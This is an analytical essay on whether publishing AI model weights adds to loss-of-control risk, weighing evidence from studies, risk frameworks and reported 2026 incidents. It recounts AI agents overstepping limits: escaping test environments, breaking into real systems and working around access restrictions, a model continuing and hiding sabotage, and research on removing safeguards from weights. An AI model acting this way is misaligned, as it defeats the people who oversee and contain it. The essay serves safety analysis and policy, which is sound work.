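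Narrow permissions also make agents less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect this to undermine their own proposal. As models improve, companies and governments will gain more by giving them wider access, and those that hold back may lose to their competitors. At some point, they argue, capable systems will have enough access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, and most paths from there end badly. They attach no probabilities to those paths, so this is a reason for concern rather than a forecast. Still, the commercial pressure is plausible, because an agent that never waits for permission finishes sooner, and its owner may see no harm from the extra access for years.

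A sufficiently capable model might also break through the limits. Gipiškis and colleagues write that a model could escape an isolated environment through flaws in software or hardware, careless settings, or manipulation of the administrators. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from such an environment. The risk of escape weakens the claim that people can set limits without knowing what a model can do. A barrier that holds an ordinary coding assistant may not hold a model that excels at finding security flaws, so the strength of the barrier has to depend on the model's abilities.

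None of these measures binds a person who has downloaded the weights. The Singapore report acknowledges that when developers don't control where an agent runs, part of the responsibility passes to the deployer, and anyone can deploy a published model. A cloud platform can offer downloaders an isolated environment, and the developers of open-source agents could make narrow permissions the default, which would protect many people who never look at the settings. But someone who wants an unrestricted agent can change the defaults. Even the limits that Rauba and colleagues build into the model would not stop them, because anyone with the full weights can set the privilege level back to the maximum.

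## Whether published weights add to the danger of losing control

Someone who runs a downloaded model can ignore every limit its developer recommends, but people disagree about whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, covers misuse and accidents but deliberately omits loss of control, because it finds "no substantial evidence" that publishing a model's weights poses a greater risk of it than hosting the model does. Advocates of a ban, such as Barnett, argue that publishing weights removes the last means of stopping a model that has gone wrong.

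Both claims could be true. An off switch matters only when a model does something that makes people want to shut it down, and perhaps no open-weight model has yet been capable enough for the lack of one to matter. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which side has the burden of proof.

### What evidence could settle it

People lose control of a model when it starts acting against their wishes and they fail to stop it. Publishing the weights could make such behavior more likely, because more careless operators would run the model, and could also make the model harder to stop. To measure either effect, researchers would have to compare the same model under hosted access and after publication. An open-weight model's deception of its testers is not evidence that publication adds danger, since a hosted copy would do the same.

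The clearest evidence for the ban would be a downloaded model that kept running on other people's machines after its operator tried to shut it off, in circumstances where a developer could have stopped a hosted model. Weaker evidence would include derivatives that often resisted shutdown when the original model did not. The case for the ban would be weaker if drills showed that cloud companies can find and stop a runaway agent about as fast as a developer can. Several years of highly autonomous open-weight models without an incident would also weaken it, provided that people were watching closely enough to notice one.

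In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents still could not sustain autonomous operation, so the uneventful releases of Llama 2 and its contemporaries provide very little evidence about the danger of publishing the weights of a model that can.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the lack of incidents should count. Suppose someone is undecided about whether each year that a highly autonomous open-weight model is available carries a 10% or a 1% chance of a serious incident.

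| Years of experience with such models, all without a known incident | Probability that the 10% view is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 10, if people would notice only half of all incidents | 39% |

Two models that are each available for a year count as two years. With no experience, the lack of incidents is no evidence against the more worrying view, and even ten years without incidents leave that view fairly plausible. Poor monitoring makes the lack of incidents weaker evidence.

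Concordia AI and Z.AI themselves warn that publishing a model's weights makes its spread and effects harder to track. This leaves less evidence for judging whether publishing weights is dangerous.

Their framework also gives reasons to expect some added danger. They count a misaligned model among the possible sources of harm, and say that open weights widen every category of these sources, partly because fine-tuning by many people produces unpredictable behavior. If a popular model has learned to game post-release monitoring, its derivatives may inherit that ability. Nobody has measured how much these effects add to the danger of losing control, so the omission fairly summarizes the data, but it is a poor reason to treat the added danger as zero, especially when a release can't be undone.

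### The danger inside the developers

Some people who take loss of control very seriously think published weights should not be the first concern. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else gets them. An internal model may also have access that no customer would grant, such as access to the code and computing power for training its successor.

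In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (November 24, 2026), danielms develops the same concern more fully, arguing that the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more powerful AI systems until nobody can contain the result. According to danielms, current open-weight models are not intelligent enough to start this process and cannot work independently for long enough. A smaller company could not use them to start it either, because AI research and training need enormous amounts of computing power. The leading companies have that power, along with internal models that are far better at AI research than any open one. danielms concludes that it is necessary to stop frontier AI development, and that this does not require banning open weights.

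danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The disclosure is a reason to check the argument carefully, and its point about computing power holds up well. A few hundred rented chips would not let anyone repeat the research program of a company that has hundreds of thousands.

However, people could lose control of a model that never improves itself. Such a model would be hard to stop if it copied itself to rented servers and earned enough to pay for them. The loss of control might be bounded rather than permanent, but it could still do great damage. The word "immediate" in the title also matters. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Hedlin thinks open-weight models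 are catching up with the best American closed ones, while danielms thinks the lead of the companies' internal models is probably widening. Both could be right if those internal models are pulling ahead of the ones the companies sell.

danielms does not trust companies to regulate themselves and points to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Such a law would address internal models directly, which a ban on downloads does not. But most of the capable open-weight models come from China, where an American law would not stop anyone from training or publishing one. Without an international agreement, the question of what to do about published weights would remain.

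In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover both public releases and risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". This seems right, because a government can require a company to supervise its internal agents and also restrict what it publishes.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, illustrates why internal use needs attention. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reviews Anthropic's disclosures about the model. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before wider internal use as an agent, but the most concerning behavior emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. An earlier version escaped a restricted environment and then posted about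 its success on public websites. When someone asked the model to end one evaluation job, it shut down others too. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, which customers never used.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili also report that Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. But when testers gave it a task in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and usually tried to hide what it was doing. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

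*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience at OpenAI, where limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

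These cases support the claim that the danger appears first at the developers. They also give more reason to host a model for a while before publishing its weights, since its worst behavior may show up only in supervised use.

### What went wrong with closed models in 2026

In 2026, several companies lost track of what their own agents could access. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January, which the company found later.

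All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case the model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. During part of that test, the model recognized that it had entered a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack.

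*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August, which also followed a mistake by an outside tester. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it.

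Agents also exceeded their limits during ordinary work. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behavior:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a fee or an access token.
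- It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the US. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the cases much less severe than the four break-ins. In most of these cases, Claude could not finish a task within its limits and worked around them instead of stopping. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says Anthropic thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents vague instructions every day, so clearer test questions would only partly solve the problem.

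In OpenAI's September incident, an agent training on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. On September 20 it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI admitted that its safety argument had assumed the model "could not access the live internet". The company stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and tested for other gaps. OpenAI ended the pause on October 1.

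Meanwhile, OpenAI was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

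### Excess reach and the limits that followed

The incidents had two causes that call for different remedies. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude had an internet connection that the testers had not meant to provide. This is the simplest form of excess privilege, and configuring the test environment correctly would have prevented it. OpenAI's search agent got past a restriction that was already in place. To contain such an agent, the developer needs stronger barriers and someone watching for escapes, as well as correct configuration.

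Both companies adopted both kinds of limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* sets out rules for hacking tests run by the company and its partners, including isolation from the internet by default. The company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring worked. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if OpenAI's monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that a halt order stops a research model's output within 35 seconds.

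Most of these limits would also work for a downloaded model, but only if its operator chose to use them:

| Limit | What it does for the developer | What happens with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| No internet during training or hacking tests | Keeps a mistake away from other people's systems | Each operator decides whether to connect the model |
| Keys kept outside the test environment | Prevents the agent from taking them | Each operator decides where to keep keys |
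| Monitoring of tool use | Reveals escapes while they are happening | The original developer sees nothing |
| Halt order | Stops the output of a job on the developer's machines | Works only on machines the operator still controls |
| Search of old transcripts | Finds incidents that everyone missed | Works only if the operator kept them |

None of the models in these incidents was running from published weights, so the incidents cannot show directly that publication makes loss of control more likely. They add to the evidence that closed models can escape too. But comparing the number of known incidents for closed models and models with published weights would be misleading, because closed developers keep enormous logs and have recently searched them, while nobody can search the logs of everyone who has downloaded a model.

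Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The wider search found no other incidents as severe as the four. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). If a stranger had been running a downloaded model, those companies might never have learned about the break-ins. Access to the transcripts is a limited advantage, though, because Anthropic still took about seven months to find the January case.

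OpenAI was much faster in September. 北京商报 reports that the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the incident and that reviewers received the alert three minutes later. If an escaped agent took one harmful action every 30 seconds, it would take about 36 in those 18 minutes, and 2,880 if its operator checked the logs only once a day. The model is equally likely to misbehave in both cases, but it can do 80 times as much under the second operator before anyone reacts. A downloader wouldn't necessarily be slower than a company, because a careful one could match OpenAI's speed and a careless company could take even longer than a day.

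The hacking tests also resembled the use of downloaded models in that Anthropic ran Claude without the safeguards against hacking that its released models have. This is standard practice in such tests, and someone with published weights can leave out the external filters too. But Anthropic warns that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce this behavior, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and testers run them many thousands of times. An office assistant running from the same weights would have far fewer occasions to break into anything.

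Axios judged that the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests and showed no sign of independent goals. This makes the incidents less alarming as a forecast of AI takeover, but it is less reassuring about control, because an agent that breaks into a company to finish a test is still doing something nobody authorized.

### What tests of open and closed models measure

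Tests can at least show whether current models have the abilities and tendencies that would make the lack of an off switch matter. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven open-weight and six closed models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They tested hacking, persuasion, deception, AI research that escapes supervision, and self-replication.

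In hacking exercises, the models solved easy and moderately difficult tasks quickly but consistently failed at tasks that required long planning or complex analysis of finished software. They also rarely recovered from their own mistakes. These results are out of date, because Liu and colleagues finished testing on January 31, 2026, months before OpenAI announced Astra, which is much better at hacking.

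Liu and colleagues' results on deception are more relevant to publishing weights. They found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of the training data was flawed. A small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on unchecked data could therefore accidentally make it less honest. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model could make the same mistake, but the developer has a chance to test the result before the customer uses it.

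The researchers also studied agents that add to their own memory and build their own tools as they work. Some of these agents learned to cheat on their goals or reused unsafe tools, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. But agents did not necessarily become less safe by interacting on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Leaving an agent to develop in public therefore has mixed effects, at least for models of that generation.

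Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine such warning signs into a single score. They borrowed an idea from criminology, where theories explain harmful conduct by a combination of motivation, ability and weak control. They then divided loss of control into three factors with 13 aspects, and measured these with 29 tasks:

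| Factor | What it measures | Aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Whether the model pursues aims people did not intend | Curiosity beyond its task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias toward AI, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability | Whether it could carry them out | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion | Whether it could continue despite oversight | Awareness of its situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

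(Sycophancy is seeking a person's approval at the expense of truth or safety.) The factors are multiplied:

Loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model therefore scores high only if all three are fairly high. A very capable model with no misaligned motive would score zero, as would a power-seeking model that couldn't cause harm.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicted failures in 20 simulated scenarios they built, with 20 cases each. In some, agents pursued hidden aims, undermined competing agents or worked together to get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and an older model, GPT-4.1, missed it when reviewing the record. Across 13 models, the score's correlation with the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared results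 scenario by scenario, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting which situation will cause trouble.

The result is promising but less firm than it sounds. A standard calculation that treats the 13 models as independent gives a plausible range of about 0.54 to 0.95 for the true correlation, but five of the models belong to the Qwen family, so they are not independent. The researchers also built each scenario from the same aspects that make up the score. The correlation therefore shows that short tests of tendencies such as deception and power-seeking agree with longer tests of the same tendencies, but it does not yet show that the score predicts failures in the real world.

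Ten of the 13 models have open weights, but the study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of publication. Its most useful comparison here is between two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in how well each evaded monitoring. Capability alone is therefore a poor guide to which model people could lose control of. Letting the Qwen models reason at length raised both their capability and their misaligned motives.

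Their formula also suggests how publication could change the danger even if the model stays the same, though Huang and colleagues do not use it this way. Suppose a hosted model scores 0.3 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion, on an invented scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying these gives an overall score of 0.072. If a downloader runs the model without a monitor, there is nothing to evade, so the evasion score is in effect 1 and the overall score rises to 0.18. If careless fine-tuning also raises the motive score to 0.5, the overall score becomes 0.30, about four times the original. A downloader with a better monitor than the developer's might instead lower the hosted model's evasion score to 0.1, for an overall score of 0.018. These numbers are not probabilities, but they show why an average over all operators can hide the few who create the most danger.

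Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning aimed at a model's particular weaknesses, together with outside monitoring, reduced failures while preserving general performance. A developer can apply both measures to a model it hosts, but once the weights are published, whoever runs the model decides whether to use either.

Neither study includes Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight models most relevant to the current dispute. Testing them would show what they can do, but not how much publishing their weights adds to the danger of losing control. To measure that, researchers could give the same harmless agent to ordinary operators and to a developer's security team, have it exceed its instructions on an isolated network, and time how long each group takes to notice and stop it. If ordinary operators were nearly as fast as the security team, Concordia AI and Z.AI would have a much better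 reason to leave loss of control out of their framework. If they took days, or never noticed, advocates of a ban would have direct evidence for part of their argument.

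## Whether safeguards survive in downloaded weights

Slow or careless operators would matter less if the model stayed within limits no matter who ran it. If developers could build limits into the weights that nobody could remove, much of the case for banning downloads would no longer hold, because even copies that nobody can recall would refuse to do the worst things. If the limits are easy to remove, a developer who publishes a model should assume that some people will run it without them.

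### Four kinds of safeguard

If someone runs a downloaded model without the filters around it, only the safeguards inside the weights remain. Researchers call attempts to undo these safeguards "tampering", which usually involves training the model further or interfering with its internal activity.

| Approach | What the developer does | What probably stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests | The dangerous knowledge, intact |
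| Unlearning | Adjusts a finished model so that it does badly on a chosen subject | Much of the knowledge, in suppressed form |
| Training against tampering | Disturbs the model during training and teaches it to behave well anyway | The knowledge, behind a stronger barrier |
| Data filtering | Leaves material on the subject out of the training data | Little of the knowledge, if the filter works |

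The first three usually come after the model has learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change. If that is right, someone who wants to restore a forbidden ability only has to remove the wrapper, not teach the model the ability again. A developer who filters the data has to decide what to leave out before paying for training, so filtering is slower to try and mistakes are harder to correct.

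### Refusals and other late additions

In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing, as Toh and Jain recount. Another team did something similar to other models with only about 100 examples. These models are weak by current standards, but safeguards added after training have since improved less than one might hope. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed attempts to make such safeguards tamper-resistant and found that people could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of further training, and often within a few dozen. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a batch of examples.) Earlier tests of one method, which trained models specifically to withstand fine-tuning attacks, had found that it struggled to do so and also damaged unrelated abilities.

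Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that people can remove the safeguards of open-weight models more easily than those of closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes open-weight safeguards as "relatively easy to remove". Like Concordia AI and Z.AI, it recommends that tests before release include deliberately retraining the model to be harmful. It also calls for tools to trace harmful versions already in circulation.

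Some models have few safeguards to remove. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it did not refuse to help with hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For many models, a user doesn't need to remove the safeguards because someone else already has. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test that found almost no guardrails left in such modified versions.

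### Leaving dangerous material out

In the most informative test of data filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology text that might help someone build a weapon. To avoid working with real weapons knowledge, they tested the models on a harmless stand-in, a public test of related laboratory and virus biology.

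The filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. The strictest version removed all the rest, while a gentler one had a small AI model review some of them and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The original multiple-choice test could overstate what a model knew, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

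The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training withstood.

This is still a small attack, taking about 17 hours on two chips. The original training used 550 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many as the attack. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the harmless test and its training texts cost over $200,000 to build, and dangerous material would be harder to collect. It is unknown how much protection this gives, and a government laboratory would presumably have the data already.

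Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. In an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal activity that harmful subjects produce, worked much better in this test, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. But no combination withstood further training and supplied passages together. The researchers also tried to lower the models' scores on real biology by teaching them false biology, but this often raised the scores.

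The models were small, had no training as assistants and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. Better attacks might also succeed where these failed. The study is good evidence that a model can still lack knowledge of a narrow subject after moderate attacks, and no one had shown that refusals could withstand as much.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps in its knowledge. A vetted vaccine laboratory may need the virology that everyone else's copy should lack, but training a second leading model for that laboratory would be far too expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get several filtered models out of one training run. The company AE Studio did the research in collaboration with Anthropic, and Dario Amodei cited it in July as a promising way to make open-weight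 models safer.

The researchers add a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject:

Layer output = general part + m₁ × virology module + m₂ × cybersecurity module + ...

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the general part learns from them only some of the time, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. During training on ordinary text, the researchers occasionally switch on a random module so that the general part gets used to working with or without it. After training, they can delete a module, which removes most of what it learned. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

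To measure what was left, they asked how far through its training an ordinary model had been when it predicted text equally well. A score of 1 means the end of training and 0.5 means halfway. In a first experiment on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.61 on a deleted topic, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen it. On topics the researchers kept, the scores averaged 0.95 and 0.96. (A story about a deleted topic still shares its grammar and most of its words with other stories, which is why 0.61 is not closer to zero.)

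They next trained models with 800 million weights on general text plus a little virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and further training on the deleted subject restored little of the lost knowledge. A model treated with an unlearning method recovered to nearly the level of a model with nothing removed. In models of up to 5 billion weights, the performance gap between deleted and kept subjects widened with size, although larger models were still better at the deleted subject than smaller ones.

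Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens in their attack, around one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They call this a "limited adversary" and expect a stronger one to recover some of the removed knowledge. So the durability of modular training is much less certain than that of filtering, even though the two looked similar in this test. Modular training's clearest advantage is with imperfectly labeled data, and no developer has perfect labels for text from the whole internet. When the researchers hid the labels of half the training texts, modular training removed subjects better than filtering did.

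A developer could use the method to publish a model without its virology module and give vetted laboratories access to the complete version on the developer's own servers. The developer would have to delete the module from the published files, because a downloader could turn a disabled module back on. Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models, and turning a modular model into an assistant that follows instructions is still an open problem.

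### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried a related approach on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During training, the company noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot AI traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the version it meant to publish and kept ordinary coding tasks.

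The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

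The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The second figure matters more to someone deciding whether to publish the weights, because the published model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Someone who wanted a model that was stronger at hacking could also have chosen DeepSeek's.

Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing a downloadable model that advanced the limits of AI hacking, and it judged that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro roughly matched a closed model from June on three of them, the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed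 the hardest network. K3.1 Pro came out in October, so this roughly fits Moonshot's aim, but it also means that the cuts gained very little time.

The experiment is a weaker test of filtering than it might appear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts could not remove anything that K3 had already learned. The experiment also compared two versions that nobody had tampered with, so it shows how much the cuts reduced the model's ability but not whether a downloader could restore that ability with a modest amount of training. Still, more developers should publish with-and-without comparisons on models this capable, since few do.

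### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also remove safeguards by accident. Suppose a dental practice downloads an assistant and fine-tunes it on old letters to patients. The training adjusts the weights to write better letters, but none of the letters contains a refusal, so nothing in the training preserves the weights that produce refusals, and they may change. The practice could end up with an assistant that writes good letters but refuses fewer harmful requests, and nobody there would have a reason to check.

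Toh and Jain cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training in this way. Similarly, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge, because they had never learned it and Wikipedia articles on other subjects did not supply it. Concordia AI and Z.AI list this kind of weakening among the accident risks in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

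Accidental loss of control deserves more attention than it gets. A terrorist has a reason to remove a model's refusals, but most people who run an agent want it to stop when told to, so they will leave a safeguard in place if it has no downside for them. Even a removable safeguard could therefore prevent many accidents, as long as it survives ordinary use.

In an earlier example, 100,000 operators each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of losing control of a model. Suppose a safeguard cuts that chance to 1 in a million for every operator whose model still has it. This figure is also invented.

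| What happens to the safeguard | Chance of at least one loss of control in a year |
|---|---|
| The model never had it | 63% |
| Everyone keeps it | 9.5% |
| 1% of operators remove it on purpose | 10.3% |
| 20% lose it through ordinary fine-tuning | 24% |

Deliberate removal barely changes the result, but only because the example assumes that people who remove the safeguard are no more reckless than anyone else without it. If those 1,000 people were each 100 times as likely to lose control of the model, the chance would be 67%, slightly worse than if nobody had the safeguard but everyone was ordinarily careful. The person who set up ChaosGPT would belong to this group. So a safeguard that survives harmless fine-tuning is worth building into a published model, but it can't replace deciding whether the model is safe in the hands of people who would remove the safeguard.

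Accidental loss is also the easier problem to work on. The makers of fine-tuning software could have it rerun safety tests after each job and warn the user if the results got worse. Users would be free to ignore the warning, but the dental practice would probably act on it.

### Whether any of this applies to autonomy

Nearly all of this evidence concerns dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested biology, Roland and colleagues tested three scientific subjects and a programming language, and Moonshot tested hacking. None of these experiments tested whether a developer can remove a model's ability to plan, obtain resources or work unsupervised for days, or whether an agent still stops on command after someone has fine-tuned it.

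There are reasons to doubt that the successes would carry over. Filtering works when the unwanted material sits in a small part of the data. Roland and colleagues could isolate Lisp because it is rare, and the text on each of their sensitive subjects was only about 0.25% the size of the general data. But a model learns from a great deal of ordinary code and text how to plan, find its own mistakes and try another approach, and users pay for these skills. An agent that can finish a week-long software project already has much of what it would need to keep itself running on a rented server. Removing those skills would make the published model much worse.

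Moonshot's result is the closest thing to direct evidence, because exploiting a software flaw takes general programming skill as well as security knowledge. The company removed the security material and kept the coding tasks, and most of the model's ability to exploit flaws remained. The weights inherited from Kimi K3 may explain part of this. But the ability would also remain if hacking depends mostly on programming skill, and autonomy probably depends even more on general skill than hacking does.

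The open-book failure is also more serious when an agent acts against its operator's wishes, because the agent does the searching itself. A model that had never read how to open a cloud account could read the provider's instructions. For misuse, O'Brien and colleagues make the fair point that the model adds little danger when information is easy to find, since a person could look it up without the model.

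Loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do, and filtering looks weaker there. Other researchers have found that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. If they are right, deleting every story about a machine that refuses to be shut down would not make a model accept shutdown. The developer would have to teach that through fine-tuning, and safeguards added by fine-tuning have been the easiest to remove.

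Filtering might still help with narrower knowledge that an escaping agent would use, such as techniques for breaking out of test environments or details of how a developer monitors its models. Few customers would miss either. An agent could rediscover or look up some of this knowledge, but that would take time and a monitor might notice.

According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online. K3.1 Pro is based on the same weights. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks, which might make some escapes harder, but there is little reason to expect that this changed how likely the model is to try.

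## Whether withheld weights stay out of reach

People can easily remove the safeguards in published weights, so a developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish has to keep the weights to itself. Withholding them helps only while no outsider obtains them and nobody else publishes an equally capable model. Outsiders might steal the weights, someone with legitimate access might leak them, or a rival might train a model that matches the withheld one, perhaps partly on its answers. All three possibilities lower the chance, in the first section's calculation, that the weights stay withheld and unmatched.

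### Theft and the five security levels

Stealing a model is much cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a model, someone who has the weights needs only its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, and enough computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees need it and it is small enough for an engineer to remember. The weights are easier to protect because the file is enormous and most people who work with a model never need to read all of it.

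RAND defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should probably stop. A company at a given level also meets the requirements of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Resources of such an attacker | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good general security practice across the company |
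| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, interfaces that resist copying |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Much stricter isolation of the weights and limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolation beyond what companies could achieve in 2024, with government help |

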